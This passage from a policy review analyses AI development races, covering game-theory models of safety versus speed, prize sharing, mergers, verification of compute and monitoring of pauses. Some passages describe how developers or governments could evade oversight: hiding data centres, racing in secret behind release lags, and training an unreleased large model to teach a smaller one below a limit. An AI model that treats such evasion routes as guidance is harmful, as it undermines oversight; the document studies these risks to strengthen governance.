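To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model like Han's earlier ones. It keeps their three strategies (always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe) and adds a fourth, which starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival.

When payoffs strongly influence switching between strategies, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 per cent, it is to always be unsafe; at 60 per cent, to start unsafe and then copy; and at 90 per cent, to start safe and then copy. Unsafe choices therefore almost disappear at 90 per cent, although the real players were unsafe more than half the time.

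In the version of the model that fits the data best, people are nearly indifferent to payoffs. A player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more has only a 62 per cent chance of adopting it, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random. This version roughly matches how often each group was unsafe, but those are only three numbers, and a different explanation might match them just as well. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model cannot confirm that falling behind makes people reckless.

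### From volunteers to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han advise governments to reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation instead of focusing only on individual risk. Their experiment could not test this advice because every player faced the same pressure, with one rival and the same prize to win. To find out whether less pressure makes people act more safely, researchers would have to run the game with a smaller prize, a shared prize or no rival.

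The players were also people competing for £2, not companies with lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect. Companies might calculate the risk more carefully, or they might race harder because they have far more to gain. And because each player's risks endangered only that player, the experiment provides no evidence about how competitors treat dangers to other people.

Penalties may still work, even though raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference in the game. A regulator is more likely to be choosing between a small penalty and a large one. The risk in the game also left an advantage in taking a single unsafe step, which a fine for each unsafe choice would have removed.

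The experiment offers some support for Askell and colleagues' prediction that shortcuts spread from one competitor to another. If companies behave the same way, stopping the first one to cut corners would also prevent some later shortcuts by others.

### The number of competitors

Economists have studied why developers cut corners by modeling how companies would behave if they calculated correctly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of a disaster but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed.

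As a simplified example, suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed, which starts at 100. If two firms spend 50 each, one that adds 10 raises its chance from 50 to about 55 per cent. If five firms spend 20 each, one that adds 10 raises its chance from 20 to about 27 per cent. The extra 10 gains more with five firms because rivals account for 80 of the original 100, rather than 50.

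Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose a disaster costs each firm 200, a safe victory is worth 100, and a firm that joins four others has a one-in-five chance of winning. If joining raises the probability of disaster from 19 to 20 per cent, the firm expects to lose 24 by taking part and 38 by staying out. It therefore joins, although every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

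More competitors do not make the race more dangerous in every model. Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, finds that danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional ones make everybody less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines how much risk the whole group can settle on. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release too early, when being first brings a large advantage, or wait too long, when they hope to learn from a rival's mistakes. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on what the winner gains and on how the danger arises.

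### How much speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, tries to measure how much each of three motives contributes to racing. First, companies discount income that arrives later. Second, each company counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, even though its rivals would be ruined too. Third, arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize.

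Gan considers three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety and the rest for serving customers. The period then lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. These two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrations.

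Slowing down gives safety research more time. Let *V* be how much one month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. If a single rule set the pace for all the companies, they would accept another month of delay as long as *V* was at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. The prize would not affect their decision, because one of them would win it anyway.

A company that sets its own pace bears only 1/*N* of the danger it adds, where *N* is the number of companies. By delaying a month, it gives up *r* and also some of its chance of winning. It therefore accepts the delay only when

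*V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N*, which simplifies to *V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)*

Here *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *π* at one half and *κ* at 0.075. This value of *κ* gives a company a year ahead of two equal rivals a 55 per cent chance of winning. The hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent a month, compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, ignoring the harm to rivals for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

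Removing these motives changes the outcome as follows:

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Each sets its own pace, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
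| One rule sets the best pace for all of them | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest would by itself close 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Making each company count all the danger it creates, including the danger to its rivals, would by itself close 61 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the two motives reinforce each other. Averaged over the two orders in which the motives can be removed, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and ignoring the harm to rivals becomes the more important cause.

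The contest's large share also results partly from Gan's method. Nobody has measured how much a head start helps, so Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes companies race at the assumed speed. The contest's share therefore includes all the speed that discounting and harm to rivals cannot explain. Real companies might hurry for another reason, such as believing the danger is small.

In Gan's model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, companies would go at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a contest, because they discount the future and are indifferent to rivals' losses. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. A company whose leaders put the risk in that range might race even if speed did not improve its chance of winning.

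Liability would have limited influence on leaders like these, because they would not expect to cause a disaster. A fine for skipping a required precaution would affect them whatever they believed about the danger. Liability could matter more to companies that take the danger seriously. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race to AGI stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile.

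### Gan's verdict on the White House Accord

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Gan also concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary promise to slow down.

The accord could still make the race less dangerous. If it led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Companies would offset some of the benefit by using 75 per cent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 per cent.

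A reduction of 21 percentage points would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement, but the accord does not require companies to use five times as much computing power for safety. The model also omits how well the audits work. Gan's verdict is therefore better supported as a statement about what the accord leaves out than as a forecast of its effects.

The ideal common rule is not a realistic alternative, because it would reduce capability research to almost nothing and stretch the takeoff to nearly six years. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would, at best, reduce the probability of catastrophe to 47 per cent.

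### One company's restraint

The models partly support Anthropic's view that one developer slowing down alone would achieve little. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm convincingly commits to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

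### Mergers

If competition drives unsafe development, governments could allow leading developers to merge. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a real merger. Gan gives every company the same computing power regardless of how many there are, whereas a merged company would own the computers of both. With twice the computing power, it could advance about 1.4 times as fast while using the same share for research. It might use the extra capacity for safety, but the merger wouldn't force it to.

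Who merges may matter as much as how many companies remain. If Polborn is right that the most reckless competitor sets the level of risk, a merger between two careful companies would achieve little. A merger between American companies would also not end the race with Chinese developers. Competition authorities normally count slower innovation as a harm, so it would be unusual for one to approve a merger on those grounds.

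### Sharing the prize

A company has less reason to hurry if it gains something even when it loses the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a model in which a firm gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

Suppose cutting corners would raise a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent but reduce the chance of a safe outcome from 95 to 80 per cent. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and cutting corners raises the firm's expected payoff slightly, from 0.475 to 0.48. If *e* is 0.5, cutting corners lowers it from 0.71 to 0.64.

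*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, in a wide range of cases, firms would benefit from promising to donate much of any enormous profit, and that they would join such a scheme more often when the competition was more dangerous. The promise is hard to make credible, because a company that had just made such a profit would have the motive and the money to break it.

In Gan's model, reducing the winner's prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. The companies could achieve this by agreeing that the winner would divide half of its prize equally among all of them. If the winner gave the money to charity instead, it would have to give away two-thirds of its prize to have the same effect. Sharing with rivals is more effective because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less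 attractive. But competitors that pool their profits look like a cartel, so a tax on exceptional profits might be easier to defend in court.

Wider stock ownership is another way to share the gains from AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI within a government framework and that people around the world be encouraged to buy shares in them. An investor who owned part of every leading developer would care less about which one won. The managers might still care a great deal, especially if their pay depended on their own company's share price.

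Sharing would be most complete if every company immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities. Nobody could then get ahead, and in Gan's model the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they would be tempted to delay publication or keep their best work secret. Publication would also help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

### Subsidies for safety work

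Public money for safety has a similar weakness to some of the rules on AI providers, because companies can respond by doing less themselves. A developer that receives a grant for tests it would have paid for anyway can spend the savings on speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make disaster less likely when there are few firms, but it makes disaster more likely once the market exceeds a critical size.

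Subsidies for better safety methods are more promising. In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, but this cancels only 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit. Making safety research a quarter more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept the same speed, and to 66 per cent once they sped up.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work both quickly and safely. The three economists also see a case for a publicly funded AI project that puts safety first, which they think could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Such a project would add a competitor, so their argument depends on more than reducing the number of developers. The project would help only if the government resisted the pressure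 to win, which may be difficult when its leaders describe AI as a race against China.

### The cost of concentrated power

Mergers and support for a few chosen companies would put a powerful technology under the control of fewer people. Gan's calculations leave out this concentration of control, along with prices and harm to the public. In Gan's model, a single company would choose the same pace as the common rule because it would have no rivals to beat or harm. But it would still ignore damage to everyone else. Customers who distrusted it would have no competitor to switch to, and a government that depended on it might hesitate to punish it.

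A developer can share the profits from winning the race without giving up control of its AI. A company that donated most of its profits could still decide how the world's most capable AI was used. Wider ownership might help if shareholders had real influence over that decision, but small investors rarely have much say in how a large company is run.

If the government can enforce it, a common rule on speed is preferable to a merger because it would reduce the pressure to race while leaving several independent companies in business. The practical advantage of a merger is that the companies no longer have to find out whether they are cheating each other.

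## Whether rivals can observe and trust each other's restraint

Companies that agree to be careful still have to find out whether their rivals are keeping the agreement. The effect of knowing more about a rival depends on the kind of information. In the models below, learning that a rival has stopped usually helps, but information about how capable it is can make a race more dangerous.

### When knowing more raises the danger

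*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

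The payoffs are the same as in the previous section's windfall-clause model. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2, and *e* is 1, so each team thinks its rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

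If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both can be completely safe. A team that reduced its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But a win would then carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and because the team already had a 50 per cent chance of winning, that risk would cancel the half-point gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team expects to lose anyway and so risks little by being careless. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The more capable team still wins, and the probability of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is one third.

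If each team knows its own capability and its rival's, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. In a very close race, the leader takes almost no precautions. The average probability of disaster rises to 42 per cent.

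The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for this example and two others:

| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With five teams, the number of competitors matters much more than what they know. In the last column, where skill counts for less and the teams are less hostile, it is safer for each team to know everyone's capability than only its own, though knowing nothing is still safest.

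Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge private when skill matters a lot or enmity is high, but warn that secrecy could make trust harder to build. Frontier developers could hardly return to complete ignorance, because they test their models constantly and publish many of the scores to attract customers.

### How seeing a stop limits a race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks at a different kind of information. In its model, two identical companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster could end both companies' profits for good, but only while at least one is still advancing. During that time, the risk depends only on the leader's technology.

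A company whose rival has stopped should continue only while the proportional gain in its profit exceeds the disaster rate. Suppose the company is worth 100 if it stops now, and another year of development would raise its profits by 8 per cent. It continues if the chance of disaster that year is 5 per cent, because its expected value rises to about 102.6, but stops if the chance is 10 per cent, because continuing would reduce its expected value to about 97.2.

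A company that stops while its rival keeps racing would not remove the danger and would be left with an inferior product. At a disaster rate of 10 per cent, the company may want to stop only if its rival stops too, which makes this a coordination problem. At 5 per cent, it would keep going even if its rival stopped.

Suppose the disaster rate is rising and has just passed 8 per cent. If company A stops and B sees this immediately, B becomes the only source of danger, and its gain from continuing no longer covers the risk, so it stops too. A can predict this, so it can end the race by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race doesn't continue past this point in any equilibrium if each company immediately sees when the other stops and knows the other is rational. The argument also works with more than two companies, since each can expect the rest to follow.

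The race also cannot end before the point when a company would stop if its rival had never started. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, these two limits are 0.51 and 0.59 on the model's time scale, so competition adds little to the danger.

That is reassuring about competition but not about safety, because the companies count only their own lost profits and could stop much too late for everybody else. Even the companies would be better off agreeing to stop earlier, since each one's progress reduces the other's profits.

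### When the news travels slowly

A company may not immediately notice that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay and give an example with extreme danger. If one unit of time is a year, a company's own progress raises its profit by 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 per cent a year. The disaster rate is 1 a year, giving a 63 per cent chance of disaster within the first year. Companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year.

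The formulas give these values, in years of current profit:

| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race until there is a disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

Stopping first is better than racing if the average detection delay is less than 15 years. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, although both would be far better off stopping. There are also equilibria in which both stop.

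The limit is as long as fifteen years because the danger in this example is so great. If the disaster rate were 0.55 a year, only slightly more than the gain from advancing, the limit would be six years.

Even with quick detection, a smaller problem remains. Each company would like to stop second so that it could advance a little further than its rival. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Faster detection reduces the gain from holding out. Once detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

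### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose some companies will never stop, whatever their rivals do. They call these companies "crazy", but a company whose managers do not believe in the danger would behave the same way. In their model, trust is the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational companies can stop in two ways. They can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Usually, stopping together requires less trust, which gives three levels:

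- With low trust, neither way works. Every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, the companies can stop together, but neither will go first. Endless racing is also an equilibrium.
- With high trust, going first is worthwhile if the rival might otherwise race forever. Two rational companies are then unlikely to do so.

Faster detection of a halt makes it easier for a company to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can make it harder for companies to stop together. A company that is supposed to stop on a certain date might keep going until it has proof that its rival stopped. Waiting is very dangerous if proof takes years to arrive but tempting if it takes months, and an agreement fails when both companies wait.

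Suppose a company in the example above puts the odds that its rival is rational at 9 to 100, a probability of about 8.3 per cent. If it stops and the rival never does, it loses 0.44 compared with racing. To make up for this at these odds, stopping must bring a benefit of at least 4.8 when the rival is rational.

| Average delay | Benefit of stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Benefit of stopping first | Does either reach 4.8? |
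|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.9 | 1.0 | Yes, stopping together |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | No |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 6.5 | Yes, stopping first |

Reducing the delay from four years to one removes the equilibrium in which the companies stop early, but reducing it further to three months makes stopping possible again. The first change happens at a delay of about 2.3 years and the second at about seven months. Even with a three-month delay, the model only sets an upper limit of 56 per cent on the chance that two rational companies race forever.

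This reversal happens when trust is very low. A company that gave its rival a 50 per cent chance of being rational would trust it enough to stop in either way at all three delays. But if each company really has a 50 per cent chance of being the kind that never stops, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them is, and disaster then follows whatever the other does.

### Capability and restraint

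The two models deal with different kinds of information, so their advice about openness only appears to conflict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. A leader that discovers a close rival learns how little safety it can maintain without risking its lead, and no team can respond to a rival's restraint with its own.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the companies know how capable an active rival is because both advance at the same speed. They also learn whether the rival has stopped, in time to respond. Knowing who is ahead tends to intensify competition, but companies that can see what a rival is doing can make their own restraint depend on the rival's actions.

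Real announcements of restraint often reveal capability too. A company that says it has paused training because its new model is dangerous also reveals that the model is very capable, which might make its rivals hurry. Openness can also reveal carelessness. The volunteers in the race experiment tended to copy their rivals, so publicising a shortcut could encourage others to take one.

### Hidden progress inside companies

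Companies can also slow down without stopping, and speed up again later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this pacing with two companies that can change their speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is lower than the maximum. Disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so companies that pace themselves advance at *g* and avoid the risk.

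Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit at full speed, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, two boundaries determine what happens:

*(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*

The first is the extra growth in profit when both companies race instead of pacing. The second is what one company gains by racing when its rival is also racing. If *α* is 20 per cent a year, *β* is 10 per cent and *g* is one half, the boundaries are 5 and 10 per cent a year. Below 5 per cent, the companies cannot sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 10 per cent, permanent racing is not an equilibrium.

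Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to three-quarters, the boundaries fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent.

Pacing also fails if AI is already too far ahead of safety research. With a disaster rate of 8 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, two evenly matched companies would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety research catch up, but would race if it needed longer.

All this assumes that each company can see the other's progress. In practice, a company may keep a new model private for months while its rivals see only what it has released. It could therefore agree to pace itself, race in secret, and have a large lead by the time its rivals found out. With the same numbers as before, pacing can survive the following lags between internal progress and release:

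| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because pacing fails even without a lag |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months would therefore prevent pacing only if the disaster rate were close to the lower boundary. But any lag also makes racing an equilibrium at every level of risk, even above 10 per cent.

The model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer releases it. This is a serious omission, because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests. Counting the danger from hidden systems would make secret racing less attractive to a company, but outsiders would be exposed to a risk they did not know about.

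### What could change these results

Both models assume that companies know the disaster rate. Suppose advancing would raise profits by 8 per cent, and one company estimates the rate at 10 per cent while the other estimates it at 5 per cent. The first might stop, and the second would see this and carry on. Companies that disagree about the danger need a shared way to measure it as well as a way to observe each other.

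*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If a powerful model remained dangerous after its developer had stopped improving it, companies would stop only when

*proportional gain in profit ≤ yearly rise in disaster rate / (discount rate + disaster rate)*

Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, and advancing raises profits by 6 per cent a year and the disaster rate by one percentage point a year. At a disaster rate of 5 per cent, a company would stop, because advancing is worthwhile only if it raises profits by more than 6.7 per cent a year. At a disaster rate of 10 per cent, that threshold falls to 5 per cent, so the company would continue. Fudenberg and Koh explain that a company already likely to lose everything has less to protect. A more dangerous technology could therefore prolong a race.

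Another strong assumption is that companies stop permanently. If they could resume, the proof that the race is limited would no longer hold. The threat of resuming could help them stop earlier, as it helps sustain pacing in the second model, or it could keep them racing longer.

Real races also have more than two competitors. If a company is 90 per cent confident that each of four rivals will show restraint, and the rivals act independently, it can be only 66 per cent confident that all four will. Competitors differ from one another too, and a company that is behind may refuse to stop at a point that suits the leader.

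### What to disclose, and to whom

A rival mainly needs to know whether a developer has stopped or is keeping to an agreed pace, not how the developer's models work or exactly how well they perform. But someone has to know about the developer's internal capabilities, because otherwise it could appear to comply while secretly continuing to race.

An independent third party could hold the detailed information and tell rivals only whether the developer was complying. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could reveal internal progress before release. If the evaluator kept the capability scores to itself, rivals would get the information that supports cooperation and less of the information that makes close races dangerous. This arrangement would also protect trade secrets and limit the contact between competitors that worries antitrust lawyers. Regulators might also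 need the scores to judge how dangerous the models are.

The evaluator has to report breaches quickly. An evaluator that notices a breach immediately but publishes every three months adds an average delay of six weeks. It would be better to report a breach as soon as the evidence is good enough and publish the full account later.

Speed alone might not be enough for rivals that barely trust each other, because each could wait for proof that the other had stopped. Evaluators at both companies could address this by supervising the two stops at the same hour, so neither company would have to go first and neither could gain by waiting. Both would have to trust the evaluators, which would be harder to arrange between the United States and China than between two American companies.

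### What outsiders could verify in 2026

An evaluator inside a cooperative company can look at its training records, but checking a rival government is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into monitoring known AI chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors could monitor known chips with cameras and by measuring power use and network traffic. They could also rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match and, as a last resort, cut the power.

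Finding hidden chips is the weak point in verifying restraint. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

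How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends on its size, which researchers often measure in H100s, after a common Nvidia chip:

| Size | Approximate power | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A unit that fits in a 12-metre container |

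The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government that tried might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could easily break some proposed limits on training runs but not others. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the data centre would need about a month for a training run of 10^25 operations and about eight years for one of 10^27. The strictest limits in proposed international agreements range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

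Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing. The same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so a company could pause training without any visible change, or falsely claim to have paused. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record an AI cluster's data traffic in a way both sides could trust. The device is so far only a schematic design, and it would not detect undeclared clusters.

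According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the hardware methods best suited to checking a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those available now would be of limited use for that purpose. The paper also describes how a developer could evade a limit on training by training a large model above the limit, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller model that stayed below the limit. Inspectors who looked only at released models would miss the breach.

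Limits on research would need different evidence, because a better method may exist only in a few people's heads and some code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and some may prove undesirable.

### How much monitoring is enough

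Monitoring does not have to catch every breach to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause AI development. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances receives 3.2 if the other does not find out in time and 1.0 if it does.

In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within those 12 months is enough to deter it, because cheating then has the same expected payoff as complying, 2.5. Monitoring this weak would take an average of 31 months to discover a breach, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

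The pause becomes harder to monitor as it goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster:

| When cheating begins | Time needed to catch up | Slowest average discovery time that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 31 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the most monitoring they would pay for takes 18 months on average to discover a breach. After month 18.9, this is no longer enough, and the voluntary agreement breaks down. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research,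 and could verify it, the agreement could last until month 25.5. Limiting new data centres during the pause should also help by slowing the growth in computing power.

No evidence supports the particular payoffs, so these dates are only illustrations. Racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to support a pause. In Gan's example, a country that overtook the paused leader would still not be the first to develop AI that surpasses the best human experts, so cheating would be worth the assumed 3.2 only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

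The comparison between unequal and equal rivals may be more useful than the dates. If the country six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for. A government that expects its rival's computing power to grow would therefore find a pause easier to monitor now than later.

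## How a regulator can tell when to intervene

Monitoring a pause may get harder with time, but a government that acts early knows less about whether it needs one. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

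Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), and many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had released it widely. Collingridge still saw hope in governments acting early with measures they could adapt to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains.

### Four rules for timing

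The proposals in the earlier sections imply different answers about when to act:

| Act when | What a government would watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The race is short | How close developers are to the prize | Nobody knows where the finish line is |
| A model shows a dangerous capability | Test results, including those of unreleased models | The dangerous model already exists |
| Harm occurs | Accidents and their victims | Some harm is impossible to undo |
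| None of these has happened yet | How long it takes to pass and enforce a law | The rule may turn out to be unnecessary |

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that safety policy should respond to demonstrated capability rather than commercial release. They wrote the report for RAND, using language models for most of the drafting and checking it themselves. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, they say, is a concern as soon as it exists. The Hugging Face incident supports their view, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator that follows this rule needs access to models before release and staff who can test them.

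Sarma and colleagues would let the government delay other policies until effects are visible. Help for workers, for instance, could depend on job losses and wage changes, as long as the government had set up the programmes beforehand.

A regulator that waits for a dangerous capability to be demonstrated may still act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes a model that could greatly speed up the development of a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government could therefore delete such a model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

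Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also warns that nobody may recognise the point of no return when it arrives. This is a good argument for steps that keep options open and do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, such as tracking AI chips while few companies make them. It is a weaker argument for immediate limits on development, which would do much more harm in that case.

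*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also argues for acting before harm has fully appeared. If many traders use the same automated tool, a flaw in it could spread losses through the market faster than a regulator could respond. Waiting for harm works better when accidents are small and one doesn't cause the next, because officials can then learn from each.

### Measuring the inputs of the race model

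Han and colleagues advised regulators to find out first whether a race is short or long. Their model counts time in rounds, which have no fixed length in days or months, but regulators can largely avoid this problem by comparing totals. A race is short when the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the income per round, *b*. This means that the prize, *B*, is much larger than *W* × *b*, all the income that developers earn before the finish.

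A regulator could therefore compare what the companies would earn during the race with the value of the prize. If two companies together earn $100 billion a year and the prize is worth $5 trillion, a five-year race counts as short, because they earn only $500 billion along the way. But the prize is hard to value. The length of a round still matters for retaliation, because a conditionally safe developer takes one round to react, and the model does not specify whether a round lasts a week or a year.

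Nobody has measured the speed advantage from skipping safety work, but figures on computing power allow a rough guess at part of it. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Under that assumption, if a company used 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, shifting the whole safety share to capabilities would make its capability research only about 5 per cent faster.

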